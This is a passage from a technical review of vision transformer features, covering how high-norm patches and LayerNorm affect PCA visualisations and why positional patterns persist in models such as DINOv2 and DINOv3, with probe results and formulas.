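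Clipping changes only the display. The PCA directions are already fixed, and the first still points roughly along $\delta$. Once the high-norm patches saturate, the first channel shows at full contrast how the ordinary patches vary along $\delta$, even though they may hardly differ in that direction. The content that would have filled the first three components moves to the second, third and fourth, and the map doesn't display the fourth. Recovering that lost content requires leaving the high-norm patches out of the fit or shortening their vectors beforehand.

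*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) divides each component by its standard deviation, doubles the result and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that compresses extreme values. In the DINOv2 illustration, the first component has a standard deviation of about 67, so scores from −30 to 30 would cover roughly two fifths of the colour range instead of 13 per cent. This scaling also leaves the PCA fit unchanged.

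High-norm patches can also disturb the other two channels. If the first component is tilted 6.4 degrees away from $\delta$, a vector of length 434 along $\delta$ has a part of length 48 perpendicular to the first component. If most of that part lies along the second component, the high-norm patches would fall outside the range of −30 to 30 on that component too.

### Unit length and the final LayerNorm

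The picture changes if every patch feature is first scaled to length one. *DINO-KNN* (2026), a method that segments images by matching patches to labelled examples, does this with DINOv3 features before comparing them. For the same DINOv2 patches, the variance can be estimated from the angles that Wang and colleagues report. An average angle of 72.8 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3, so the total variance is about 0.7, and the mean of the normal patches has a squared length of about 0.3. The high-norm patches are only 3.1 degrees apart, so their mean has a length close to 1. If the two means are roughly perpendicular, $\|\delta\|^2$ is about 1.3 and the gap contributes

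$$0.0237 \times 0.9763 \times 1.3 \approx 0.03$$

That is about 4 per cent of the total, compared with more than half before scaling. If the means pointed in opposite directions, it would be about 8 per cent. The gap may then drop out of the first three components, or it may still form the third if the content that would otherwise form it has little variance.

The final LayerNorm has a similar effect. Before applying its learned gains, it gives every patch feature the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, which is 32 in a model with 1,024 channels. The gains can then make a high-norm patch longer or shorter than its neighbours. For example, if 90 per cent of the patch's squared length lies in a few channels that the gains shrink almost to zero, the patch keeps only about a third of its length and may end up shorter than its neighbours.

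After either operation, a high-norm patch still points in an unusual direction and doesn't resemble the patches around it. It can therefore still have an odd colour in a map whose components come entirely from the content.

The amount of correction needed also depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues found that the maximum patch norm in DINOv2 Large drops so much at the last layer that they used the second-to-last layer to identify outliers. High-norm patches may therefore distort a PCA map of the last layer less than one would expect from the figures for the giant model, even without LayerNorm.

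### Do published maps use features from before or after LayerNorm?

PCA maps differ in whether they use features from before or after the final LayerNorm. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* specifies features from after it. The *DINOv2 PCA visualization code* (2023), a public script, also uses these, reading the output that DINOv2 labels as normalised patch tokens. Pacheco's web app, *DINOv2 Features Visualization*, takes features from before LayerNorm and applies min-max scaling, the combination most exposed to high-norm patches. This probably does little harm in the app because it uses DINOv2 Base, which has no separate high-norm group, but the same code could fail with the giant model.

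Other sources leave the question open. Siméoni and colleagues recommend the final LayerNorm but plot patch norms from before it, because LayerNorm would largely remove the differences. Lightly's tutorial uses the features its software wrapper returns, without specifying which stage they come from. Wang and colleagues describe how they made their maps, including scaling each component to 0–255, but don't mention LayerNorm or clipping. A norm plot and a PCA map in the same paper may therefore be based on different vectors.

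### Specks, flat colour and failed foreground cuts

High-norm patches are most recognisable as isolated specks scattered across the map, often in sky or other uniform areas. In the DINOv2 maps that Wang and colleagues publish, all the high-norm patches in an image have the same colour, which is consistent with their feature vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. Ordinary content rarely produces this pattern, because unrelated patches, such as a cloud and a piece of wall, would have to match each other in colour but differ from the patches around them.

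Baxevanakis and colleagues compared how feature maps look with how the norms are distributed. In OpenCLIP Base, the distinct high-norm group coincides with saturated areas in the maps. In DeiT-III Small, the long tail coincides with scattered noise. The maps of DINOv2 Base are nearly clean. They inspected only a few models, but these observations fit the calculation, because a distinct group far from the rest produces a large $\delta$, while a gradual tail has no single gap that could dominate.

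Whether specks appear can also depend on which vectors the map shows. When Darcet and colleagues plotted the intermediate steps of the object-finding method LOST for OpenCLIP, spots appeared in the background with keys and queries but not with values. They suggest that the value projection filters out the outliers. A projection $P$ replaces $\delta$ in the formula with $P\delta$, and if $P\delta$ is close to zero, the high-norm patches add almost no variance.

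Foreground cuts are more fragile than colours because they use only the first component. Oquab and colleagues' cut, which keeps patches with positive scores, works only if that component separates object from background. In the DINOv2 illustration, the component would instead separate high-norm patches from normal ones. The high-norm patches would score around 424 and the normal ones would average −10, so the cut would keep the high-norm patches and any normal patches that score more than 10 above the normal average. If the component's sign were flipped, the cut would discard the high-norm patches and keep most of the image.

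Pacheco's app would fail more visibly in such a case. By default it keeps patches that score above 0.6 after minimum-to-maximum scaling. If high-norm patches scored near 1 and all others below about 0.13, it would keep only the high-norm patches, about 38 of the 1,600 in its grid. A second PCA would then stretch the tiny differences between these near-identical vectors over the full colour range. Flipping the sign of the component would make the app keep all the other patches instead.

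*Oh-A-DINO* cuts at the median, which avoids the problem of scale because the median hardly moves however large the outliers' norms are. But this doesn't correct the direction of the first component. If that component follows $\delta$, the median divides the ordinary patches by a minor difference between them. The mask may still look plausible because it covers half of the patches.

Oquab and colleagues report that their cut delineates the main object very well. Given the calculation, that would be surprising for unnormalised features if 2.37 per cent of patches had high norms. Their maps more likely use features taken after LayerNorm, or come from a model or images with few such patches. When the cut works, it also removes most high-norm patches before the second PCA sets the colours, because these patches lie mostly in the background. A map with a blank background can therefore look clean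 even if the model produces many high-norm patches.

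## Do patch features carry patterns that depend only on position?

In many vision transformers, the patch features contain patterns that stay at the same place in the grid whatever the image shows. High-norm patches, in contrast, mostly fall in different places from one image to the next. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the positional patterns with three simple observations on DINOv2. Later studies measured them in more models, either by predicting each patch's coordinates from its feature or by using white noise as the input. These studies found strong positional patterns in DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, but the evidence for CLIP and DeiT-III seems to conflict.

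### Three observations on DINOv2

Yang and colleagues gave DINOv2 an all-zero input. The patches then differ only in their positional encodings, so any variation between the output features should come from position. The output had a grid-like pattern that closely resembled the one in the feature maps of a cat photograph.

They also compared the standard DINOv2 with a version trained without positional encodings, and the artefacts were visible only in the standard version. This result is partly inevitable, because attention alone can't tie a pattern to a particular place in the grid. But if the artefacts had some other origin, they could still have appeared without the encodings.

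The third observation comes from a video. The scene changed considerably between frames, but the artefacts stayed in roughly the same place.

All three are visual comparisons of feature maps, and such a map can be misleading when the input is blank. Pawlowsky and colleagues found clear bars in the PCA map of an all-zero image from their version of DINOv2 with ALiBi. This version measures distances on a wrapped grid, where all positions are equivalent, so all patches of a blank image should have identical features. They suspected rounding errors, which the colour scaling of a PCA map can magnify, and the bars disappeared when they added small random numbers to the distances. In the original DINOv2, the pattern was less affected when they added noise to the positional encodings. The original also showed structure when the input was random noise, but the ALiBi version did not. Rounding errors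 are therefore unlikely to explain what Yang and colleagues saw.

*Geometry without Position?* (2026) describes a test that compares two overlapping crops of the same photograph. Patches in the overlap show identical pixels but have different positions in the two grids. Their features become less similar as the offset between the crops grows, and the paper attributes the whole decline to positional encodings. However, the crops also differ outside the overlap, and attention carries information from there into the shared patches, so some of the decline may come from this difference in content.

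### Content, position and their interaction

Yang and colleagues describe the output of a vision transformer as a sum of three terms:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{pos}) + h(x, E_{pos})$$

Here $f$ depends only on the image $x$, and $g$ depends only on the positional encodings $E_{pos}$, so $g$ is the same for every image. $h$ covers whatever depends on both. For example, if a band along the edge were stronger in dark images than in bright ones, the difference would be part of $h$. In a model without positional encodings, $g$ and $h$ reduce to a constant that can be merged into $f$.

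The equation doesn't determine the terms by itself, since one can move any fixed vector from $f$ to $g$ without changing the sum. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, use a definition that gives a unique answer. If $F_p(x)$ is the feature at grid position $p$, they write

$$F_p(x) = \mu + a_p + c_p(x), \qquad a_p = \mathbb{E}_x[F_p(x)] - \mu$$

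where $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions. The positional part $a_p$ is how far the average feature at one position departs from the overall average. The remainder $c_p(x)$ contains everything specific to the image, including most of what Yang and colleagues assign to $h$.

Doshi and colleagues applied this to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using DINOv2 Base with registers and a supervised vision transformer of the same size. In the deepest layers of both models, a linear probe on the full features identified a patch's exact position about 20 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing. The probe did no better than chance on $c_p(x)$ alone. They also plotted the positional parts $a_p$ on their first three principal components. In DINOv2, the points formed a sheet in which neighbouring grid positions stayed neighbours at every layer. In the supervised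 model, the sheet collapsed almost to a line by layer 5.

Photographs tend to have sky at the top and a subject in the middle, so averaging over them can leave typical content in $a_p$ as well as the effect of the positional encodings. Separating the two requires images whose content doesn't vary systematically with position.

### Are these the artefacts that Darcet and colleagues found?

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patches in DINOv2 only at the three largest model sizes. Yang and colleagues saw similar-looking artefacts in the Small and Base models, but these could not be identified by unusual norms. They concluded that artefacts are not limited to large, thoroughly trained models and that positional encodings are a more fundamental factor.

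The two groups were probably looking at different things. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that norms in DINOv2 Base form a single narrow peak, so the artefacts that Yang and colleagues saw in this model can't be high-norm patches. Yang and colleagues also found weak artefacts in a DINOv2 trained with registers, which would be surprising if high-norm patches were the only source. Positional encodings, meanwhile, don't explain why high-norm patches tend to fall on uniform parts of the image, wherever those are. But the two effects can overlap, as in the vertical stripes of high-norm patches that Darcet and colleagues traced to the position table.

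### Predicting coordinates from features

Pawlowsky and colleagues measured positional patterns with a linear probe that predicts a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates, each scaled from 0 to 1. They chose 100 electron-microscope images of materials such as powders, fibres and porous sponges. These images look much the same from one side to the other, so their content offers few clues to position. They also used 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of white noise.

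They fitted a separate probe to each image, using about 2.5 per cent of its patches, and tested it on the rest. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|y_i - \hat y_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|y_i - \bar y\|^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true position of patch $i$, $\hat y_i$ the predicted position and $\bar y$ the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the centre scores about 0. Negative scores mean that the fitted probe did worse than guessing the centre.

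| Model | Micrographs | Textures | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small+ | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 Small, with registers | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| MAE Base | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Segment Anything (image encoder) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DINO Base | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DeiT Base | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP Base | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA-02 Base | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
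| Supervised ViT Base | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

A score of 0.97 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 per cent of the image's width in each coordinate, and 0.86 to about 11 per cent. CLIP's score of 0.12 corresponds to an error of 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent from always guessing the centre.

When Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the coordinates with random numbers, the scores were low for every model, so the probe was not flexible enough to fit just any target. The results changed little when they held out whole regions of the image, which made it harder for the probe to infer position from similar content in nearby training patches. The scores for DINOv2 and DINOv3 were also as high on white noise, which has no gradients in its content, as on micrographs.

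Two other studies found a strong positional pattern in DINOv3. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a paper on automated electron microscopy, compared every patch with a reference patch at the edge or in the centre and averaged the similarities over 45 micrographs. Patches near the reference patch were the most similar to it, and the effect was stronger in later layers. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) compared the feature at a point in one image with all patches of another image. The similarity map showed a pronounced pattern tied to the coordinates with DINOv3 and a much weaker one with DINOv2.

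#### Channels that act as ramps

Some individual channels carry positional information. Pawlowsky and colleagues probed each channel of DINOv2 Small and found a few whose values rise or fall steadily across the grid, either diagonally or outwards from the centre. These channels changed in the same way across a satellite photograph and a micrograph of a nickel alloy. MAE has such channels too, but the supervised models in the study do not. Setting the four most positional channels of DINOv2 to zero lowered its score only from 0.86 to 0.84, so most of the positional information must also be available from the other channels.

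#### Does a probe work on another image?

A large part of the positional pattern is shared, even between very different kinds of image. In a separate run, DINOv2 probes fitted to one micrograph scored 0.80 on held-out patches of that micrograph, 0.59 on a different micrograph and 0.49 on a texture photograph. If the pattern were identical in every image, the probes would have worked equally well on all three.

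The drop in $R^2$ from 0.80 to 0.59 could come entirely from the predictions all being shifted in one direction by about 19 per cent of the image's width. Such a shift lowers $R^2$ even if the predictions have the right layout, and it can happen when the average feature differs between two images. The drop therefore does not mean that a quarter of the pattern is specific to each image. Other possible explanations include an interaction between content and position, the term $h$, and a probe that partly relied on gradients in the first image.

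### White noise as input

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, took the idea of an input without content further by giving each model white-noise images of 448 by 448 pixels, in which every colour value of every pixel is drawn independently. Neighbouring patches then have nothing in common, so any spatial pattern must come from the model. They mainly studied the attention keys of the last layer, whereas Pawlowsky and colleagues probed the output features.

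For one noise image they subtracted the average key and computed the principal directions, as for a PCA map. Each direction gives one score $c_a$ per patch. To measure whether neighbouring patches have similar scores, they used Moran's $I$, a statistic for spatial data:

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}$$

$N$ is the number of patches, $w_{ab}$ is 1 if patches $a$ and $b$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ab}$. $I$ is roughly the correlation between the scores of neighbouring patches. A smooth ramp gives a value near 1, scores without spatial structure give a value near 0, and a checkerboard gives −1. Lin and colleagues counted a direction as coherent if $I$ exceeded its expected value by at least $3/\sqrt{N}$. On DINOv2's 32 by 32 grid, this puts the threshold at about 0.09.

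In DINOv2 Base, the first 62 directions passed before one failed, compared with the first 13 in DINOv3 Base. The leading directions of DINOv3 formed smooth waves across the whole image, with $I$ between 0.96 and 1.00. DINOv2 had a mixture of gradients and patterns aligned with the grid. DINO had only weak gradients amid noise.

Moran's $I$ can't establish on its own that a pattern is tied to position. A model that averaged each patch with its neighbours would turn white noise into smooth blobs, but the blobs would be in different places each time. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the response recurs from one noise image to another. They used eight noise images, subtracted the average key from each response to obtain $R_1, \dots, R_8$, and computed

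$$\kappa = \frac{\left\langle \frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} R_i,\; \frac14\sum_{i=5}^{8} R_i \right\rangle}{\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\|R_i\|^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. To see what this index captures, write each response as $R_i = G + \varepsilon_i$, where $G$ is the average response over all possible noise images and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part due to this particular one. The $\varepsilon_i$ of different images are independent, so their products cancel on average, and

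$$\kappa \approx \frac{\|G\|^2}{\|G\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2}$$

The index is the share of the variation between patches that recurs on every noise image. $G$ differs between patches only because of their positions, so it corresponds to Doshi and colleagues' positional part $a_p$, but is computed on white noise instead of photographs.

For DINOv3, $\kappa$ was 0.95 to 0.96, so its keys responded almost identically to every noise image. It was 0.65 to 0.78 for DINOv2, 0.48 to 0.58 for DINOv2 with registers, and 0.67 for MAE. It was lower for DINO (0.20 to 0.24) and MoCo v3 (0.08), both trained without a patch-level loss. To illustrate the difference, Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut, which finds objects by grouping similar patches, on 50 noise images. It returned the same box 46 times with DINOv2 Base and all 50 times with DINOv3 Base, while with DINO the boxes were scattered.

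On photographs, image content also affects the features, so these shares do not carry over directly. A low $\kappa$ can also occur alongside fairly good coordinate prediction, as in DINO Base, which has a $\kappa$ of 0.20 but a probe $R^2$ of 0.71 on micrographs and 0.52 on noise. Some of this gap may arise because one measure uses keys and the other uses output features. But a probe can also detect a weak signal if it lies along a consistent direction, whereas $\kappa$ depends on how much of the variation the signal explains. PCA ranks directions by variance, so $\kappa$ is the more relevant measure for a PCA map.

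### Why do CLIP and DeiT-III show grids but score low on the probe?

Yang and colleagues saw noticeable artefacts in CLIP and DeiT-III, and clear ones in EVA-02, which learned partly by reproducing CLIP's patch features. Yet in the coordinate probe, CLIP scored 0.12, EVA-02 0.09 and DeiT, the predecessor of DeiT-III, 0.21. Yang and colleagues found very few visible artefacts in DINO and MAE, but in the probe DINO scored 0.71 and MAE 0.79.

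A likely explanation is that the probe detects smooth gradients and can miss repeating grids. Suppose a feature contains a wave that repeats $k$ times across the width of the image, and a linear probe has to predict the horizontal coordinate $u$, which runs from 0 to 1. The best possible score from $\sin(2\pi k u)$ is

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

One full wave gives the linear probe a score of 0.61, two give 0.15, four give 0.04 and eight give less than 0.01. A grid that repeats many times can therefore be easy to see in a map but add almost nothing to the probe's score. A non-linear probe has the same problem, because patches one period apart have the same value. This may be why Pawlowsky and colleagues saw the same trends with a small neural network as with the linear probe.

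The visual evidence fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues describe the patterns in DINO and MAE as mostly low-frequency, meaning they vary slowly across the image, and this is the kind of pattern the probe can detect. DINOv2 has fine grids as well as gradients, and it has both visible artefacts and a high probe score.

The small training sample probably adds to the effect. A micrograph of 600 to 800 pixels has roughly 1,800 to 3,200 patches in DINOv2's grid, so 2.5 per cent is only about 45 to 80 patches, fewer than the number of channels. With so few examples, the probe must predict the positions of all other patches from a few known ones. That works if features change gradually across the grid, but much less well if each position has its own pattern, unrelated to those of its neighbours.

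Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) show in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* that such signatures are possible. They shuffled the patches of each image while leaving the positional encodings in place, then trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images to identify each patch's exact grid position. Using the features entering the last layer, the classifier was right 8.1 and 35.3 per cent of the time in two supervised models, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. So supervised models can keep a good deal of positional information, even though the one Pawlowsky and colleagues tested scored near zero.

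In another experiment, Mannes and colleagues shuffled the position table itself, so that neighbouring patches no longer received similar vectors. After two layers, the classifier still identified nearly every position. But in one of the supervised models, the rank correlation between two patches' feature similarity and their closeness in the grid fell from 0.76 to 0.01. A classifier can therefore read position from features that don't vary smoothly across the grid.

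The explanation is an inference, and it is better supported for DeiT-III than for CLIP. Yang and colleagues also computed a score that can capture non-linear links, including repeating ones, between a single channel and a coordinate. DINOv2 scored 0.44, DeiT-III 0.34 and CLIP 0.11. CLIP's low score might mean that its positional pattern is weak compared with its content. The score would also miss a checkerboard, because it compares a channel with one coordinate at a time and every column of a checkerboard has the same mix of values.

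Differences between the models complicate the comparison further. Pawlowsky and colleagues tested DeiT instead of DeiT-III, and the CLIP model in *Denoising Vision Transformers* had additional training on ImageNet classes. A more direct test would be to fit the probe to waves of several lengths instead of ramps. Computing $\kappa$ for CLIP and DeiT-III would also help, since it includes any recurring pattern, smooth or not. Lin and colleagues report $\kappa$ for 24 models, but not for these two.

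## Why do positional patterns survive to the last layer?

A vision transformer uses position to interpret an image, but it doesn't have to keep that information through to the last layer. Some models lose most of it along the way, while in DINOv3 position accounts for nearly all of the response to white noise. The proposed causes are the positional encoding, the patch-level loss and, for DINOv3, Gram anchoring. The evidence best supports a combination of the first two. The encoding controls how position enters the network and which patterns the network can build from it, and the patch-level loss keeps those patterns strong up to the last layer. The suggestion that Gram anchoring contributes has not yet been tested.

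### Position from layer to layer

Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted a left-to-right probe to each channel separately, in every layer, and averaged the scores over 15 images. In DINOv3, which applies rotary encoding (RoPE) in every layer, the channels became more positional with depth. In DINOv2, which adds a learned encoding once at the input, many channels followed the left-to-right gradient in early layers and fewer did later. But a probe that could use all of DINOv2's channels together did about equally well in every layer, so combinations of channels still carried the positional signal after it became harder to find in single channels.

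Mannes and colleagues tracked position information through four 12-layer models with learned position encodings. The table shows how accurately their classifier predicted exact grid position on images with shuffled patches, where chance is 0.5%.

| Model | Entering layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Supervised, with stronger augmentation and regularisation | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 |
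| Supervised, with sharpness-aware optimisation | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| DINO | 69.2 | 96.6 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 68.8 |

The four models have the same kind of encoding and the same size, but their last-layer figures range from 8 to 91 per cent, so a learned encoding doesn't have to fade. RoPE doesn't guarantee a strong pattern. In the same study, the rank correlation between feature similarity and closeness in the grid was 0.85 at the last layer of DINOv3, but only 0.36 to 0.43 in three classifiers that use RoPE.

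The encoding determines when the grid structure appears. DeiT-III and one of the RoPE classifiers share a training recipe, but DeiT-III has the structure from the input onwards, while the RoPE model starts with none and builds it through attention over the first few layers. Models with learned encodings and RoPE models also respond differently to losing the structure. In the models with learned encodings, about 20 components of a sparse autoencoder carry most of the row and column structure. When Mannes and colleagues set these components to zero before the third layer, the structure did not come back. In the RoPE models, they switched off the rotations in the first six layers and restored them afterwards, and 50 to 71 per cent of the structure had returned by the last layer.

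One model in the study has both a learned encoding and rotations. Without the rotations, its correlation stayed normal through the first half of the network, then fell to 0.09 at the last layer, compared with 0.43 in the intact model. Without the learned encoding, the correlation started near zero and rose to 0.42. The late structure in this model therefore comes from the rotations, which fits the idea that repeated encoding preserves positional information.

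DINOv3 fits that idea less well. At the last layer, it had 85 per cent of its normal positional structure when rotations were applied only in its first six layers, and 50 per cent when they were applied only in its last six. DINOv3 mostly builds its positional structure early and then retains it, so the repeated rotations can't fully explain why the pattern is so strong at the end.

### How a relative encoding reveals absolute position

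A patch's absolute position can be read from its feature even with RoPE, which makes the attention score between two patches depend on the offset between them. An offset from a fixed point gives an absolute position, and in an image that point can be the border or a token that RoPE does not rotate.

If an attention head mostly attends to the patch immediately to the left, it has no such patch to attend to in the leftmost column. Its attention weights must still sum to one, so the weight goes elsewhere, and the border patches receive something different from the rest. Later layers can pass this difference inwards. As expected, when Mannes and colleagues probed row and column separately at the fifth layer of four RoPE models, the probes were right for 95 to 100 per cent of patches at the border but only 14 to 56 per cent in the centre, with chance at 7.1 per cent.

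The [CLS] token and the registers belong to no patch, so RoPE leaves their keys unrotated. Take one pair of numbers from the query $q$ of a patch at position $m$, and the matching pair from the key $k_r$ of a register. The rotation $R(m\theta)$ turns the query by $m\theta$ and the key stays put, so the pair contributes

$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)\cdot k_r = \|q\|\,\|k_r\|\cos(m\theta + \varphi)$$

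where $\varphi$ is the angle between them before the rotation. The result depends on $m$ itself. If $\theta$ is small enough, the cosine can rise or fall steadily from one side of the image to the other, which gives a smooth gradient.

Zivanovic, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners* that a learned [CLS] token lets a RoPE encoder reconstruct absolute positions. They tested this on sequences of ten identical values placed at random positions between 0 and 50. With the [CLS] token, the mean squared error of the predicted positions was between 0.003 and 0.062, depending on model size. Without it, the error was 200, close to the 208 expected from always guessing the middle of the range.

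The second result makes the [CLS] token look more important than it is. Any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so attention could not have changed anything in this test without a [CLS] token, and the border could not have helped. The border does help in photographs, where patches differ. When Mannes and colleagues blocked all attention from patches to the [CLS] and register tokens, the probes were still right for 72 to 91 per cent of border patches.

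### A toy attention layer

To see which positional encodings can produce a coordinate grid, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer with 4 heads and 32 channels. The layer had to output each cell's horizontal and vertical coordinates from a 32 by 32 grid of random numbers that stayed the same throughout training. It succeeded with learned encodings, fixed sinusoidal encodings, and both one- and two-dimensional RoPE, but failed with ALiBi and with no encoding.

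The failure without an encoding shows that the layer could not simply memorise which random numbers belonged to which place. But the fixed input makes the task easier for RoPE than it would be in a real model. A few cells with distinctive numbers could serve as landmarks, and offsets from them would give the coordinates. The experiment therefore shows that RoPE can express a coordinate grid for one input, but not that training on photographs would produce a grid that recurs across inputs.

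The result for ALiBi also depends on its setup. In the version that Pawlowsky and colleagues added to DINOv2, distances wrap around, which removes the border as a reference point, and all heads have the same slope. When they let the heads learn their own slopes, the PCA maps became less uniform. They suspect that heads with different ranges can together rebuild position over several layers.

A further experiment on DINOv2 gives stronger evidence that the encoding matters. Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the model's encoding and trained the modified model to match the original's features, including their positional patterns. The patterns came back with a sinusoidal encoding but largely did not with ALiBi. The encoding thus limits which patterns a model can express, but something in the training also has to favour them.

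### The patch-level loss

Lin and colleagues examined whether the training objective affects how well positional patterns survive to the last layer. They computed their noise index, the share of the variation that recurs on every white-noise image, in every layer of 24 self-supervised models. Four of these models were trained with a loss on the whole image only, and the other 20 had a patch-level loss. The two groups hardly differed at first, and both averaged 0.72 about a third of the way through the network. After the middle layers, the image-level group's average fell steadily to 0.18, while the patch-level group's average stayed between 0.68 and 0.75.

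At the last layer, the index averaged 0.22 for DINO, 0.68 for iBOT, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3. The difference between DINO and iBOT is the most informative because iBOT introduced the patch-level loss that DINOv2 and DINOv3 later adopted, but otherwise follows DINO in data, architecture, cropping and [CLS] loss.

Released models can still differ in smaller ways, so Lin and colleagues trained their own pairs of ViT-S/16, a small transformer with 16-pixel patches. In one experiment, they trained two models from scratch for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images. Both models used the same random seed, data order, augmentation and schedule, but one used only DINO's image-level loss, while the other also used iBOT's patch-level loss. The model with the patch-level loss had a strong positional pattern in its last layer within 10 epochs, and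 its pattern remained stronger than the other model's for the rest of training. It also had higher nearest-neighbour classification accuracy, at 69.7 per cent against 66.3.

The reverse experiment continued training the released iBOT model for 20,000 steps, either with the full loss or with the [CLS] loss alone. The index stayed high with the full loss but dropped sharply within the first half of the run without the patch-level loss.

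These experiments are the most direct evidence on the cause because they change the training objective but not the positional encoding. They don't quite isolate the effect of the loss, though, since only the models with the patch-level loss were trained on images with hidden patches. The masking itself may therefore contribute. The experiments also cover only one small architecture.

Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden patches trains a model to strongly expect certain content in each patch, and that these expectations appear when the input is noise. Masking may explain why the expectations are tied to position. iBOT replaces every hidden patch with the same learned vector, so at the input only the positional encoding distinguishes one hidden patch from another. To predict different content at different places, the network has to use position, and the result has to reach the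 output, where the loss applies. An image-level loss does not require a separate prediction for each patch.

The patch-level loss explains why the pattern is strong better than why it exists at all. DINO has no such loss, yet Mannes and colleagues' classifier could still identify the exact position of 69 per cent of DINO's patches, and 91 per cent for the supervised model with sharpness-aware optimisation. In these models, position may remain readable while accounting for only a small part of the variation in the features.

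EVA-02 is harder to explain. It uses RoPE and was trained partly to predict patch features, but it scored only 0.09 on the coordinate probe of Pawlowsky and colleagues. They class it as a supervised model, so later training on labels may have weakened the pattern, much as removing the patch-level loss did in iBOT. EVA-02 may instead have repeating grids, which this probe can miss.

### What DINOv2 does with position

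Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute positional patterns to self-supervised training in general. Doshi and colleagues do the same in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, which compares DINOv2 with a supervised model. The noise index suggests a narrower cause, because DINO and MoCo v3 are both self-supervised but scored no more than 0.24 on it.

The comparison by Doshi and colleagues is still useful because it shows what form position takes and how attention uses it. They obtained the positional parts $a_p$ by averaging over images. In DINOv2, these parts kept the shape of a two-dimensional sheet, which preserves the layout of the grid, but in the supervised model they collapsed almost to a line. Exact position could still be read about equally well from the deepest layers of both models.

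The "bi-orthogonal" part of the method concerns attention. For each head, Doshi and colleagues multiplied the query and key matrices into a single matrix $W = W_QW_K^\top$ and took its singular value decomposition. Before scaling, the attention score between the patches at positions $p$ and $r$ is then

$$x_p^\top W x_r = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x_p)(v_i\cdot x_r)$$

Each term pairs a query direction $u_i$ with a key direction $v_i$. If we substitute $x_p = \mu + a_p + c_p$, where $c_p$ is the content part, and do the same for $x_r$, the score splits into products of content with content, content with position, and position with position, plus terms involving the overall average $\mu$. The squared size of each product measures its contribution.

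In both models, most of the total came from content-content and content-position pairs. Content-position pairs made up a larger share in DINOv2 than in the supervised model in every layer. An attention head that pairs content with position might respond to a dog's ear differently depending on where the ear is. DINOv2 therefore seems to use position in late layers, so training would favor preserving it.

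This evidence is correlational, and the two models differ in training data and patch size as well as objective. The supervised models that Mannes and colleagues studied also rely on position. Before the third layer, swapping positional components between patches of the same image lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than swapping them between patches at the same position in different images. Yet one of these models retains little readable positional information at the last layer, so using position early is evidently not enough to make it survive.

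### Does Gram anchoring amplify position?

Neither RoPE nor the patch-level loss fully explains why DINOv3 scores so much higher than DINOv2. *INSID3* (Cuttano et al.) suggests that Gram anchoring may be responsible.

DINOv3's developers introduced Gram anchoring because long training improved image classification but damaged the patch features. Segmentation accuracy peaked after roughly 200,000 training steps and then declined, as unrelated patches became more similar. To repair this, they took an earlier version of the model, called the Gram teacher, and required the current model to reproduce its pattern of similarities:

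$$\mathcal{L}_{Gram} = \left\| X_SX_S^\top - X_GX_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the current model's patch features for one image, each scaled to length one, and $X_G$ holds those of the Gram teacher. $X_S X_S^\top$ and $X_G X_G^\top$ are tables of cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. The features can change as long as their similarities stay close to the teacher's. Gram anchoring began after a million steps.

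Cuttano and colleagues propose that this constraint may also strengthen correlations with absolute position while making the features spatially consistent. They don't test this. It is plausible if patches in the Gram teacher resembled each other partly because they were close together in the grid, since the loss would then restore those similarities too. The loss has no term for position, so any such effect has to come from the teacher.

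Gram anchoring is not necessary for a strong pattern. The 17 models outside the DINOv3 family that trained with a patch-level loss, including MAE, iBOT and DINOv2, scored between 0.48 and 0.79 on Lin and colleagues' noise index. The DINOv3 models they measured (Small, Base and Large) did not train with the Gram loss themselves. They were trained to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model, which did. If Gram anchoring strengthened the pattern in these smaller models, the effect must have come through that teacher.

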